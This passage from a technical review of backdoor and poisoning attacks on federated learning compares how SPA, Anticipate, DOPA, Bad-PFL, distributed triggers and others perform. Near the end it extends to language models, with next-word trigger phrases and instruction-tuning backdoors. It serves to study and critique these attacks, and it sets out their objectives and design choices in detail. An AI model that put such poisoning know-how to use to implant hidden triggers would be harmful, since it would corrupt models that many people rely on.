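Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed 20,000 clean images for their pixel-pattern backdoor, about 31 times the 640 that each participant normally trained on. For their semantic backdoors, 640 ordinary images and at most 27 backdoor images were enough. A pixel pattern has to work on any picture, which presumably makes it harder for the model to learn the pattern from a few hundred images without changing how it classifies everything else.

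A trigger can also overfit to quirks of the few pictures the attacker used to compute it. This is probably the smaller problem, because a 5 by 5 colour patch has 75 numbers to adjust, while the network Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained has 2.7 million weights.

The global model can make up for some of the missing data, because it has already learned from everyone's pictures. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SPA*, use it as a teacher. The attacker keeps an unchanged copy of the global model and searches for a trigger that makes this copy predict the target label. The attacker then trains a second copy, with weights w, to reduce:

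D( h(w; T(x)), h(w; b) ) + λ × D( h(w; x), h(Gₜ; x) )

Here h stands for the internal features a model computes for a picture, b is a picture from the target class, and D measures how much two groups of features differ. Reducing the first term makes the features of marked cars more like those of birds. The second term keeps the features of ordinary pictures close to the teacher's, and λ sets the weight of this term.

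This training step uses no false labels, so SPA is not dirty-label poisoning in the strict sense, though the result is the same. The attacker must also control the training loss, not just the data.

Zhu and colleagues tested SPA with one malicious participant out of 100. The attack lasted from round 2,000 to round 2,100, and the server selected the participant about ten times. SPA's attack success rate on CIFAR-10 under plain averaging was 99.91%, compared with 67.03% for an ordinary dirty-label attack. Removing the teacher term reduced SPA's success rate to 56.72% and main-task accuracy from 92.55% to 83.54%.

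With the teacher but without the trigger search, the success rate was 68.05%, about the same as the ordinary attack's. Most of SPA's advantage therefore came from the optimised trigger. Zhu and colleagues describe this trigger as a "natural backdoor" that already exists in the global model, so it would probably work some of the time without poisoning.

### Missing classes and the wrong mix

SPA needs pictures from the target class. A participant in the running example would have about 50 birds on average, but an uneven split can leave it with very few or none. Zhu and colleagues tested SPA with Dirichlet parameters from 0.5 to 1,000, and it still reached 99.65% on CIFAR-10 at 0.5, the most uneven split they tested. Qin and colleagues used a parameter of 0.1, which gives most participants pictures from only a few classes.

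Ordinary dirty-label poisoning can do without real birds, because the attacker can label marked cars "bird". But a malicious participant's mix of classes still affects the attack. Zawad and colleagues compared 25 different mixes and found that the success rate varied widely. The mix often mattered more than the number of malicious participants or poisoned examples. They measured how far it was from the overall mix with the chi-squared distance:

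χ² = Σ (Oᵢ − Eᵢ)² / Eᵢ

Eᵢ is the share of class i in all the training data, and Oᵢ is its share in the malicious data. With ten equally common classes, the distance is 0 for a participant with the same mix, 1 for a participant with equal numbers of examples from only five classes, and 9 for a participant with a single class. Attacks tended to work better when the distance was small.

To exploit this, the attacker has to know the overall mix, which is a form of auxiliary knowledge. When Zawad and colleagues gave malicious participants a false mix, at a distance of about 0.8 from the real one, the average success rate fell from 0.8 to 0.46. Half of the participants in each round were malicious in these experiments, so the size of the effect for a lone attacker is uncertain. An attacker who knows the real mix can match it only by leaving out or repeating examples, which does not help if the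 attacker has no examples of a class.

### Borrowing knowledge from a public model

In federated prompt learning, participants adapt a large public model without changing its weights. *SABRE-FL* (Khan, Chandio and Anwar, 2025) studied backdoors in this setting using CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million picture-text pairs to match pictures with text. Each participant trains only a prompt, a few lists of numbers placed in front of each class name, and by default uses eight pictures per class.

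CLIP turns the picture and every class name into lists of numbers and chooses the name whose list is closest to the picture's. The attacker adds faint noise to a picture and adjusts the noise until the picture's list is closer to the target name's list than to the true name's. The attacker can aim this noise at the word "bird" without any pictures of birds, because CLIP has already been trained to match such pictures with the word. Even so, the attack generally became stronger as the number of local pictures per class increased.

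In the threat model of Khan and colleagues, a quarter of the participants are malicious. Each attacker computes its own trigger and gives false labels to its pictures that contain the trigger. The attackers know the CLIP model and the training procedure, but the threat model does not specify whether they know the aggregation rule or have any extra data.

Whether CLIP counts as auxiliary data depends partly on the definition. All participants use the same model, so it gives the attacker no advantage over the honest ones. But CLIP learned from 400 million image-text pairs, so the attack's success is weak evidence of what a participant could do with only its own few pictures.

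### Simulating the honest participants

The attacker cannot see the updates that the server will average with the malicious one, or those that honest participants will send in later rounds. Model replacement deals with this by assuming that the honest updates nearly cancel out. Wen and colleagues instead simulate them using the attacker's own data. Their method, Anticipate, looks for malicious weights w that minimise:

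Σ(i = 1 to k) [ ℓ(backdoor; Gₜ₊ᵢ) + ℓ(clean; Gₜ₊ᵢ) ]

Gₜ₊ᵢ is the simulated global model i rounds later, and the two losses measure how well it handles the attacker's backdoored and clean examples. To simulate a round, the attacker trains a few models to stand in for honest participants, each on a random batch of the attacker's clean examples, and averages the results. The malicious model is included in the average only in the first of the k rounds. The attacker then calculates how a small change in w would affect the losses in all k rounds, adjusts w and repeats the simulation with new random batches.

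For example, suppose the attacker can create the backdoor by changing either of two weights. Changing the first adds 0.4 to the margin for "bird" in the next global model, but honest training halves this effect every round. Changing the second adds only 0.3, but the effect shrinks by just 10% per round. An attacker who looks one round ahead would change the first weight. Over three rounds, however, the first weight's effects add up to 0.7 and the second's to about 0.81, so an attacker using Anticipate would change the second. A3FL applies a similar idea to the trigger by simulating unlearning, whereas Anticipate keeps the trigger fixed and chooses the weights.

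They tested Anticipate on a server that limited the size of updates. The attacks took place in randomly chosen rounds out of the first 500: 50 rounds for the Reddit posts and 100 for each of the other two tasks. These were the average success rates after the last attack:

| Task | Without looking ahead | Anticipate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, uneven data | 47.55% | 73.75% |
| Next word in Reddit posts | 10.97% | 31.26% |
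| Positive or negative tweets | 26.88% | 29.93% |

The simulation helped a great deal with pictures and Reddit posts, but hardly at all with tweets.

Wen and colleagues tested the Anticipate attack with 100 to 700 pictures for the attacker and 500 for each honest participant. The attack was already effective with 100 pictures, and the backdoor was more robust when the attacker had more.

The simulation represents other participants poorly when data are uneven, because it draws every simulated participant's data from the attacker's own examples. A hospital that treats only one disease, for example, would simulate a network of hospitals that all treat that disease. The attack weakened as Wen and colleagues made the data more uneven, but it still beat the attack without simulation at a Dirichlet parameter of 0.25.

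### Can substitute images replace real data?

Wen and colleagues also tried replacing the invented participants' pictures with random noise, which worked poorly. This is only a partial test of data-free attacks, in which the attacker trains on substitute images instead of real examples of the task, because the attacker still had 500 real pictures for making the backdoored examples. The result also doesn't show how well better substitutes would work, such as photos of similar objects or realistic generated pictures. Wen and colleagues mention earlier attacks that generate additional data for the attacker.

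A lack of extra data limits real attackers more in some tasks than in others. Anyone can photograph cars or download pictures of birds, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues note that attackers can produce their own images with the backdoor feature. For a model that classifies everyday objects, assuming that the attacker has no extra data is therefore mainly a convenience for experiments. The assumption is more realistic for a hospital network, because scans of a rare disease are much harder to find.

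### One trigger for several training paths

DOPA, short for "divergent optimization path attack", also simulates training on the attacker's data, but uses the simulation to choose the trigger. The attacker makes several copies of the global model, three by default, and trains each on a different part of the local data with a different learning rate. The attacker then looks for one trigger that minimises the average loss over all K copies:

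(1/K) × Σ(k) [ (1/N) × Σ ℓ(Gᵏ; T(x), y\*) ]

For each copy Gᵏ, the attacker calculates the direction in which to change the trigger, then combines these directions, giving more weight to copies on which the trigger already works well. The attacker takes a larger step if the directions agree. Qin and colleagues measure agreement with the cosine similarity of each pair of directions, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. They average these similarities, counting negative values as zero. For three copies with pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and −0.3, the agreement is 0.5.

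The different learning rates are meant to substitute for the varied data that the attacker lacks. Qin and colleagues show that updates vary more with higher learning rates, just as they do with more uneven data. But updates can vary by similar amounts without containing similar information. For example, copies of a model trained only on cars at three different learning rates will become different from each other, but none will learn anything about birds.

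DOPA was nevertheless very successful in tests on CIFAR-10. One of 100 participants was malicious, and the attack lasted 50 rounds, so the server would select that participant about five times. With mildly uneven data and plain averaging, DOPA's success rate was 100%, barely higher than A3FL's 99.2%. The gap was much larger with very uneven data, where DOPA reached 99.99% and A3FL only 17.02%.

Some of this success did not require poisoning. Qin and colleagues tested a DOPA trigger on a model trained without malicious participants, and the attack succeeded 50.38% of the time. The trigger therefore worked partly as an adversarial perturbation, even on a model the attacker had not computed it for.

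It is less clear how much the separate training paths contribute. Qin and colleagues compared two, five and ten copies, and the backdoor lasted best with five. When they removed the DOPA component, the success rate was close to zero, but this apparently removed the trigger search as well as the simulation. A fairer test would keep the search and use only one copy.

### Guessing the server's rule

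An attacker who simulates the server may guess the wrong aggregation rule. The Anticipate attack simulates a server that averages the updates. Wen and colleagues tested it against Krum, which keeps only the update closest to its neighbours, and against the median, which uses the middle value for each weight. Both rules were very effective against the attack but noticeably reduced main-task accuracy.

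DOPA does not simulate the rule. Qin and colleagues tested it against 12 defences that the attacker knew nothing about, and with mildly uneven data its success rate was above 90% against ten of them. The exceptions were Krum, at 42.75%, and FLTrust, at 46.02%. (FLTrust compares each update with one that the server computes from its own trusted data.)

The Krum figure may not reflect a backdoor, because in some runs the trigger still worked on 40% to 50% of the pictures even though Krum had rejected every malicious update. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder collection of pictures, the success rate under Krum was only 0.88%, which suggests that the trigger did not work there without poisoning.

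The attacker can also learn about the server from the global model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggest that an attacker who does not know the multiplier needed for model replacement can increase its multiplier from round to round and measure the backdoor's accuracy each time. This is slow for a lone participant, which has to wait until it is selected again to see each result.

Their method for avoiding detection, by contrast, assumes that the attacker knows which detector the server uses. They justify this with Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should remain secure even if its enemies know how it works. This is a sensible way to test a defence, but the results do not show what an attacker without this knowledge could achieve.

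### Private layers that the attacker never reaches

In personalised federated learning, each participant has a version of the model suited to its own data. In some systems, this is a separate private model kept close to the global one by a penalty. In others, participants share most of the layers but keep some private. In FedRep, for example, the private part is the end of the network, which turns internal features into a label. In FedBN, it is the normalisation layers, which rescale the network's internal values. An attacker can poison the shared layers but has no access to other participants' private ones.

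Fan, Hu and colleagues (2025) investigated in *Bad-PFL* why earlier backdoors often fail in such systems. When participants had separate private models, two existing attacks succeeded about 90% of the time on the global model but typically 60% to 80% of the time on the private ones. Without the penalty that keeps the private models close to the global one, the success rate on the private models fell to about 10%.

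One experiment on systems with private layers froze the shared layers of a poisoned model and retrained only the private ones for 15 steps, using both clean and triggered images. The attack success rate rose to nearly 100%, while the same retraining on an unpoisoned model left it at around 10%. The shared layers must therefore have already contained the backdoor, but the private layers had not learned to respond to it.

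The attacker cannot retrain anybody else's private layers, so Fan and colleagues look for a trigger to which those layers already respond. The trigger has two parts:

T(x) = x + δ + ξ

The trigger has two parts. A generator produces the first, δ (delta), a faint pattern with features of the target class. The second, ξ (xi), is noise that hides the features of the true class. Each part changes a pixel value by at most 4 on a scale of 255. For example, honest participants' private layers learn from real images of birds to connect bird-like features with the label "bird", and a trigger with those features exploits that connection.

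On CIFAR-10, with ten malicious participants out of 100, Bad-PFL had a success rate of 97.95% against FedRep, while the best of six other attacks reached 28.41%. Against FedBN, Bad-PFL reached 82.22% and the best of the other attacks 59.48%. Removing δ reduced Bad-PFL's success rate against FedRep to 12.82%, while removing ξ reduced it to 79.32%.

The backdoor's success rate was still 80.12% after honest participants had retrained their FedBN models on clean data for 45 steps. Fan and colleagues explain that the backdoor comes from natural data, so further training on such data does not remove it. But an adversarial perturbation would also survive this retraining, so a test on matched unpoisoned models is needed here too.

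The trigger is also demanding to use, because the attacker needs the picture's digital file, its true label and a copy of the global model to calculate ξ.

### Help that the restrictions leave in place

All these attackers lack something important, but the experiments also give them advantages that a real attacker might not have:

| Attack | Main restriction | Remaining help |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipate | Data from one participant | 50 or 100 attacks in 500 rounds |
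| DOPA | One participant, about five selections | A clean, pretrained global model at the start |
| SPA | One participant, about ten selections | A global model after 2,000 rounds, and pictures of the target class |
| Bad-PFL | No access to private layers | Ten malicious participants that share a generator |
| Attack on CLIP prompts | Eight pictures per class | A public model, and a quarter of the participants |

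Anticipate's attacker controls only one participant at a time but attacks more often than a single participant could expect to be selected. On CIFAR-10, the server selects ten of 100 participants per round, so each can expect to take part in about 50 of 500 rounds. The 100 attacks on that task therefore correspond to about two malicious participants. Wen and colleagues say they chose the number of attacks so that the simpler attack would have some success.

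Starting from a trained model helps the attacker, who can compute the trigger from a model that already recognises the classes well. Later updates will also change that model less. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that backdoors inserted in the very early rounds soon disappeared, so the results for DOPA and SPA may not hold for an attacker who has to begin at the start of training.

Bad-PFL depends less on sharing between attackers than the table might suggest. The ten malicious participants take turns training the same generator, so it learns from all their data. But Fan and colleagues also report a success rate of 94.01% with a single malicious participant, apparently against FedRep.

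Researchers can also tune an attack's settings on the same task they use to measure its success. Anticipate looks nine rounds ahead on CIFAR-10, three on Reddit posts and two on tweets. When Wen and colleagues compared values on CIFAR-10, nine gave the highest success rate at the end of training. An attacker on a live system cannot rerun the training to find the best value. Here the attacker would not have needed the best value to benefit, since every value above three did better than not looking ahead.

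Luck is harder to rule out for DOPA because Qin and colleagues ran all their experiments with the same random seed, the number that determines every random choice in a simulation, including which participants the server selects. A participant is selected five times in 50 rounds on average, but has about an 11% chance of being selected at most twice. Results from one seed cannot show how well the attack would work for an attacker selected so rarely.

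## How many malicious participants, and for how long

A malicious participant affects the global model only in rounds when the server selects it, so the number of malicious participants is a poor measure of an attack's strength. *SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026), a review with its own experiments, defines the attacker's budget with five numbers: how many participants the attacker controls, how many malicious updates they submit, how many poisoned examples went into those updates, how much weight the updates have in the server's averages, and how many trigger pixels the poisoned examples contain in total.

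Two attackers can control different numbers of participants and still submit the same number of malicious updates. For example, four participants that each join one round submit as many as one participant that joins four rounds. If the server's defence rejects some of these updates, fewer reach the global model.

### The odds of being selected

In the running example, the server draws ten of 100 participants per round, so a lone malicious participant appears in 10% of rounds. If the attacker controls four, the chance that at least one of them appears is:

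1 − (90/100 × 89/99 × 88/98 × 87/97) ≈ 35%

Suppose four of 100 participants are malicious and the server draws 10 at random each round. The chance that it leaves out all four in a given round is about 65%. Over 200 rounds, the four would submit about 80 malicious updates on average, compared with 20 for a lone participant. The server would draw all four together in only about one round in 19,000.

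The odds that a round includes a malicious participant can be similar in a much larger system. Suppose an attacker controls 100,000 of a billion phones, or 0.01%, and the server draws 5,000 phones per round. At least one malicious phone then appears in about 39% of rounds, but each malicious update makes up one 5,000th of the average, compared with a tenth in the small system. If all updates count equally, the attacker's average share of the weight equals its share of the participants, which is 4% in the small system and 0.01% in the large one. If the server draws only 50 phones per round, a malicious one appears about once in 200 rounds.

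### Shares in papers and in deployed systems

Many papers allow for almost half of the participants to be malicious. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), which proposes a defence, assumes only an honest majority, which it calls a standard assumption. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) considers up to eight malicious participants out of 20. This limit comes from Krum, a rule that keeps only the update closest to its neighbours and needs more than 2m + 2 updates to cope with m malicious ones. Such limits are the worst case a defence is meant to withstand, and they may be far higher than any attacker could achieve.

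Other experiments use smaller shares of malicious participants. *XFED* (2026), which studies attackers who do not communicate, simulates 10,000 participants and varies the malicious share from 1% to 30%. Dao and colleagues set the share at 10%. *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2025) considers values such as 1%, citing earlier work that judged them realistic for most deployments.

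Even 1% is 100 times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider plausible for model poisoning on phones, and ten times their figure for data poisoning. They found that earlier research on attacks against overall accuracy had typically simulated 50 to 100 participants, 20% to 50% of them malicious. For Google's keyboard, a 25% share would mean 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues add that somebody who could reach a double-digit percentage, such as an insider at the app's developer, could probably control the server as well, which would leave little need for malicious participants.

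The smallest malicious share that a simulation with 100 participants can test is 1%, so even the lone attackers in most of these experiments make up an unrealistically large share for training on phones. Larger shares can be realistic when the participants are organisations. If 20 hospitals train a model together and one is dishonest, the malicious share is 5%.

*Mingling with the Good* notes that several earlier papers also assume the attacker controls enough participants that the server chooses some of them in every round. In the running example, an attacker would need 91 of the 100 participants to guarantee this.

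### Splitting a trigger between participants

In 2020, Xie and colleagues proposed the distributed backdoor attack, which splits a trigger among several malicious participants. The trigger might consist of four short bars near the top-left corner of a picture. Each of four participants adds one bar to some of its training pictures and labels those pictures with the target class. When the model is in use, the attacker adds all four bars to a picture.

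Xie and colleagues reported that the distributed attack, which split the trigger among four attackers, was more effective, lasted longer and was harder to detect than an attack by a single participant with the full trigger. But the comparison changed both the number of attackers and whether the trigger was split, so it doesn't separate the two effects. Many later attacks built on the distributed attack, and researchers commonly use it to test defences.

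Lian and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of coordinated backdoor attacks and found that none had compared a split trigger with a full trigger used by the same attackers. They made this comparison with 100 participants, ten per round. They tested one attacker using the full trigger, four attackers all using the full trigger, and the same four using one bar of it each. Every version started from the same clean model and used the same data and sequence of participant selections. The attack lasted 200 rounds, followed by 100 rounds of honest training. In a variant, the attackers joined every round for 20 rounds.

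The project comprised 875 training runs, 20 of which did not finish, and each comparison used five random seeds. These were the average attack success rates on CIFAR-10 for one network, ResNet-18, when the server selected participants at random:

| Attack | At the end of the attack | After 100 honest rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One participant, full trigger | 51.5% | 17.2% |
| Four participants, full trigger | 87.0% | 53.2% |
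| Four participants, one bar each | 86.4% | 43.6% |

Using four attackers instead of one raised the result by about 36 percentage points at both times. Splitting the trigger among the four made almost no difference at first but lowered the result by 9.6 points later.

Adding attackers raised the success rate in every seed of every comparison, with average gains of 7.5 to 83.4 points. The 83.4-point gain came from a test with 14 attackers, and the largest gain with four was 64.6 points. Splitting the trigger changed the success rate by −16.5 to +18.5 points when both versions had the same opportunity to adjust their local training.

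That condition matters because the split attack initially did up to 56.1 points worse than the full-trigger version on small networks that classified handwritten digits or clothing. Lian and colleagues had set the attackers' local training to two passes through the data, which was enough for the full trigger but often not for the pieces. When they let each version use the best of two, four or six passes, both did best with six, and the split version did 0.8 to 8.7 points better.

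They also recreated a version of the original attack in which four attackers each send one enlarged update in turn. After 100 honest rounds, the four attackers with the split trigger had a success rate 8.5 points higher than a single attacker who sent one update, in line with the advantage Xie and colleagues reported. But four attackers with the full trigger did 22.8 points better than that single attacker, and a single attacker who sent four updates came within 6.1 points of those four. In this setting, the number of malicious updates mattered much more than the number of participants who sent them.

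### Each piece becomes a trigger

Lian and colleagues tested every combination of the pieces of a distributed backdoor and found no model that needed all of them. Dao and colleagues, by contrast, write that the backdoor activates only when all the necessary fragments are present.

Of 60 models that learned from single pieces of the trigger, 19 gave the target label at least 80% of the time when only one piece was present. In the median model, the best single piece was 86% as successful as the full trigger. When the attackers trained on the full trigger, the median was 19%, and no single piece reached an 80% success rate.

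The difference comes from the training objective. A participant that labels pictures containing one bar as "bird" trains the model to respond to that bar, and nothing in its data makes the response depend on the other three. An attacker can therefore use a smaller mark than the full trigger, and a defender who tests only the full trigger will miss the smaller ones.

### When the pieces are far apart

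Splitting the trigger among attackers helped most when its four bars were in the corners of the image. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the split trigger's success rate after 100 honest rounds was 9.6 points lower than the full trigger's when the bars were close together, 3.8 points higher when they were eight pixels apart, and 16.6 points higher when they were in the corners. Moving the bars to the corners raised the split attack's success rate by 28.5 points, to about 72%, but barely affected attackers who used all four bars.

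The corner layout also helped on a second network, on grey versions of the CIFAR-10 pictures and on a collection of traffic signs. Its advantage was largest on the grey pictures, at 18.5 points, and smallest on the traffic signs, at 2.6 points after the honest rounds. On the small networks for digits and clothing, however, the split attack with corner pieces was about 63 points worse at the end of the attack. Longer local training had removed the earlier disadvantage, but Lian and colleagues did not repeat this test with it.

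The experiment does not show why placing the bars in the corners helps, because moving them there changes both the distance between them and their distance from the edge of the picture. Lian and colleagues describe these tests as exploratory because they added them after seeing their main results.

Attackers can also use overlapping pieces of the trigger. When each of the four attackers used two neighbouring bars, the backdoor lasted about as long on CIFAR-10 as it did with the full trigger, even though each poisoned picture contained half as many trigger pixels.

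*Beyond Traditional Threats* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) took overlap further by giving each of 14 participants a different combination of one, two or three of the four pieces. After 120 honest rounds, the attack's success rate exceeded that of the ordinary distributed attack by 34.9 points on handwritten digits, 8.8 on CIFAR-10 and 56.8 on traffic signs. The two attacks altered a similar total number of pixels, but the new attack used 14 attackers and the ordinary one used four.

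Lian and colleagues compared a similar attack with one in which 14 participants all used the full trigger. On CIFAR-10, the combinations added 1.0 point at the end of the attack and 9.1 points after 100 honest rounds. Increasing the number of attackers from one to 14 added 48.7 and 58.2 points at those same times. The combinations seem to make the backdoor last somewhat longer, but most of the benefit comes from having more attackers.

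### When the server selects attackers at random

In the original experiments with repeated attacks on images, all four malicious participants joined every round of the attack. Dao and colleagues instead let the server select participants at random, and compared a split trigger with a fixed patch, using the same number of attackers and trigger pixels for both. On CIFAR-10, the split trigger succeeded 37.8% of the time and the patch 58.2%. On FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, the rates were 0.2% and 65.2%.

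Their explanation is that the pieces reinforce one another only if the attackers take part together. When Dao and colleagues restored conditions like those in the original experiments, the split attack became stronger and lasted longer.

Lian and colleagues found less support for this explanation on CIFAR-10, where splitting the trigger made almost no difference by the end of the attack, whether the attackers joined at random or together. Joining together helped on the small network for clothing, where it reduced the split attack's disadvantage from 53.8 to 20.5 points. Dao and colleagues also used a small network for FEMNIST, so their attackers may have trained too briefly to implant the separate pieces.

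### Attackers who do not know about each other

Independent attackers may try to implant different backdoors in the same model. In *Infighting in the Dark*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) simulated three attackers who each had a separate trigger and target label and did not know about the other two. The server selected ten of 100 participants at random in each round, and the attacks lasted 100 rounds.

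With ordinary fixed triggers on CIFAR-10, the average success rate was about 32%. This average is misleading because the three attackers were competing, and one had a success rate above 90% while the other two had less than 6% combined. With A3FL's optimised triggers, all three succeeded, with an average of 99.5% and only 0.2 points between the best and the worst.

Li and colleagues attribute the competition to fixed triggers producing internal features that resemble one another but not those of any ordinary class, so the attackers need the same weights for different purposes. Li and colleagues' own attack, Mirage, avoids this by making triggered pictures resemble the target class. The attacker trains a small detector to tell triggered pictures from ordinary ones of that class, then adjusts the trigger so that the detector misclassifies them. Mirage's average was also 99.5%, and it stayed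 above 98% with anywhere from one to five attackers.

The reason optimised triggers coexist may be simpler. A trigger that already works as an adversarial perturbation needs little change to the weights, so it conflicts less with other triggers.

In *Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), eight independent attackers took turns, ten rounds apart. Each sent one update multiplied by 100. Every backdoor worked nearly 100% of the time in the round of its attack, but its success rate fell to almost zero before the next attacker's turn. Competition between attackers cannot have caused the first of these falls, because no second attacker had yet acted.

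On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the last attacker's backdoor still had a success rate of 99.3% at the end, but main-task accuracy was 0.5%, the same as random guessing. The model was probably giving the last attacker's label to almost every picture, with or without a trigger. A success rate measured after an attack is hard to interpret without the main-task accuracy from the same time.

### Success during the attack and afterwards

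A high success rate while malicious updates are still arriving shows that the attacker can keep a backdoor working, but not how long it would last without them. To measure persistence, an experimenter has to stop the attack, continue training with honest participants only, and test the trigger again after a stated number of rounds. Lian and colleagues found that 12 of the 19 studies they reviewed reported no such period of honest training.

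The attack schedule with the higher success rate when the attack ends can have the lower rate after further honest training. Lian and colleagues compared two schedules on CIFAR-10, each with four attackers using the full trigger and an expected 80 malicious updates. When the attackers joined every round for 20 rounds, their success rate was 92.0% at the end of the attack and 32.0% after 100 honest rounds. When random selection spread the updates over 200 rounds, the rates were 87.0% and 53.2%.

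How long a backdoor must last without being renewed depends on how often malicious participants are selected. In a small group, a malicious participant can renew the backdoor every ten rounds or so. If a malicious phone is selected only once in 200 rounds, the backdoor has to survive about 200 honest rounds before it is renewed. The backdoor also has to last if the operator removes the malicious participants or continues training for some time before releasing the model.

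### Why honest training erases a backdoor

Honest participants' training keeps changing the weights that a backdoor depends on, even though they aren't deliberately removing it. This happens even if the trigger is a mark that appears only on the attacker's pictures, so that the honest participants' data contains no marked cars labeled as cars. Liu and colleagues compare this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an earlier skill as it trains on a new task.

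Suppose the backdoor needs a weight of 0.80, while the best value for ordinary pictures is 0.50. If each honest round removes a tenth of the remaining difference, about half of it is gone after seven rounds. If the weight hardly matters for ordinary pictures, honest training might remove only a hundredth of the difference per round, and halving it would take 69 rounds.

Backdoors built on rare inputs fade more slowly, partly because few honest participants have correctly labelled examples to counteract them. Dao and colleagues add that rare kinds of pictures have natural features that can carry over from one example to another. A fixed patch relies on the model memorising one particular pattern, and they argue that ordinary training disrupts that memory more easily.

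In Neurotoxin, a 2022 attack, the attacker instead estimates which weights honest participants are changing most and avoids changing them, so that the backdoor depends on weights that later honest updates will rarely change. In the example, the attacker would choose the weight that takes 69 rounds to move halfway.

Chameleon, from 2023, changes the model's internal features using contrastive learning, which trains a network to give some pictures similar features and others different ones. The attacker trains the model to give a marked car labelled "bird" features more like those of real birds and less like those of ordinary cars. Honest participants who train on birds should then help preserve the backdoor, because they strengthen the connection between those features and the label "bird".

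Dao and colleagues found that both methods depend on whether the malicious participants share the same training data. Participants with different data choose different weights to avoid or different features to adjust, so their updates point in different directions. Together they change more weights, including some that honest participants also use, so honest training erases the backdoor more easily. An attacker who controls several phones could copy the data between them, but each phone would then train on more than its own examples. Dao and colleagues also report that the Neurotoxin experiments used the same dataset to train and test the backdoor, which may make it look more reliable than it would be on new examples.

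Data sharing cannot be the only difficulty, because Neurotoxin also did poorly with a single attacker. In a CIFAR-10 comparison by Lian and colleagues, its success rate was 8.3 points lower than that of ordinary poisoning at the end of the attack and 3.8 points lower after 100 honest rounds. By then, Neurotoxin had kept about 31% of its initial success rate and the ordinary attack about 33%. Lian and colleagues caution that their adaptation of Neurotoxin may perform worse than the carefully tuned original.

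### How many rounds backdoors last

Dao and colleagues define a backdoor's lifespan as the number of rounds after the attack for which its success rate stays above 50%. After each 300-round attack, they watched another 300 rounds of honest training. The table gives the results under plain averaging, with the average success rate over the last 30 rounds of the attack:

| Trigger | CIFAR-10: success rate | CIFAR-10: lifespan | FEMNIST: success rate | FEMNIST: lifespan |
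|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 58.2% | 263 rounds | 65.2% | 48 rounds |
| Split trigger | 37.8% | 0 | 0.2% | 0 |
| Rare inputs | 46.6% | 0 | 91.6% | 198 rounds |
| A3FL (optimised) | 96.9% | 299 rounds | 60.1% | 40 rounds |
| IBA (optimised) | 100% | 299 rounds | 97.6% | 299 rounds |

The experiment could record a lifespan of at most 299 rounds, so backdoors with that lifespan may have lasted much longer. A lifespan of 0 can mean that a backdoor was already below the threshold before the attack ended, rather than that it faded quickly. The one built on rare inputs, for example, had a success rate of 46.6% on CIFAR-10 near the end of the attack. Lifespan also depends on the starting success rate, so a backdoor that falls from 100% to 51% gets a longer lifespan than one that falls from 52% to 49%.

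The 50% threshold also favours optimised triggers, some of which worked on up to 60% of CIFAR-10 pictures before any poisoning. A trigger that kept working that well would stay above the threshold even after honest training had completely erased the backdoor. On FEMNIST, A3FL's optimised trigger did not outlast the fixed patch.

Backdoors lasted longer in other experiments. In Li and colleagues' test with three independent attackers, A3FL and Mirage still had average success rates above 90% when training ended after 900 honest rounds, while the other attacks faded quickly. In two text tasks with enlarged updates, Dao and colleagues measured success rates above 95% throughout the 200 rounds they tracked after the attack.

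The server's learning rate also affects how long a backdoor lasts. In Dao and colleagues' tests, a rate of 1 replaced the global model with the average of the trained models, and lower rates moved it proportionally less far toward that average. With a fixed trigger, a higher rate gave each update more influence, so malicious updates implanted the backdoor sooner and honest updates made it fade faster afterwards. At 0.1, the backdoor took longer to implant but lasted longer. Dao and colleagues recommend a rate between 0.4 and 0.6 as a compromise.

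This makes lifespans from different papers hard to compare, even when the papers use the same dataset and trigger. If the honest updates were the same size, 100 rounds at a rate of 0.1 would move the global model about as far as 10 rounds at a rate of 1.

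## When the label is text

Anyone who looks at a photo of a car can see that the label "bird" is wrong. But in a language model's training data, the label may be a single word or a whole answer, and often it is not objectively right or wrong.

### What counts as a false label

A next-word model takes its labels from the text itself. If a participant types "the soup was cold", then "cold" is the label for "the soup was". The label is correct even if the soup was hot, because the model's task is to predict what people type, not what is true. An attacker who types one sentence a thousand times therefore misrepresents how people write without mislabelling anything.

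In instruction tuning, a language model learns to follow requests from examples that pair a request with an answer, and the whole answer is the label. Some answers are plainly false, such as a wrong date. Others, such as a refusal to answer a harmless question or a harmful answer to a harmful question, may contain no false statement and be wrong only by some standard of how the model should behave. Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024) point out in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* that label flipping was designed for classification and does not transfer directly to this kind of training.

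| Training task | Label | What an attacker can falsify |
|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction | The next word in the participant's text | How often people write a phrase |
| Instruction tuning | The whole answer | The facts, the tone, or the decision to answer or refuse |
| Preference tuning | A mark for the better of two answers | The mark |
| Reinforcement learning with checked answers | None; a program scores each answer | Whatever the program does not check |

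The test suggested earlier for disputed labels was whether the attacker would have chosen a different label without the trigger. It still works for some of these attacks. For example, if a participant trains a model to refuse requests that contain a certain word, the refusals are dirty labels, because the attacker would have labeled the same requests with answers if the word were absent. The test cannot be applied to attacks that have no trigger.

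### A sentence with a chosen ending

Bagdasaryan and colleagues built their word-prediction backdoor from ordinary Reddit posts, which they joined into sequences of 64 words. The attacker overwrites the end of each sequence with the same trigger sentence, such as "pasta from Astoria is delicious", and counts the loss only at its last word:

L(w) = −(1/N) × Σ log P(w; "delicious" | cᵢ, "pasta from Astoria is")

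Here cᵢ is what remains of sequence i, and P is the probability that a model with weights w assigns to "delicious" after that text. Because the sequences all begin differently, the model learns to suggest the word after the phrase, whatever text precedes it. Anyone who types the phrase triggers the backdoor without knowing it.

A user would hardly notice an odd suggestion, because even without an attack the model predicted the next word correctly only 19.3% of the time. The attacker could also implant ten sentences at once. Each worked at least 90% of the time immediately after the attack, and main-task accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

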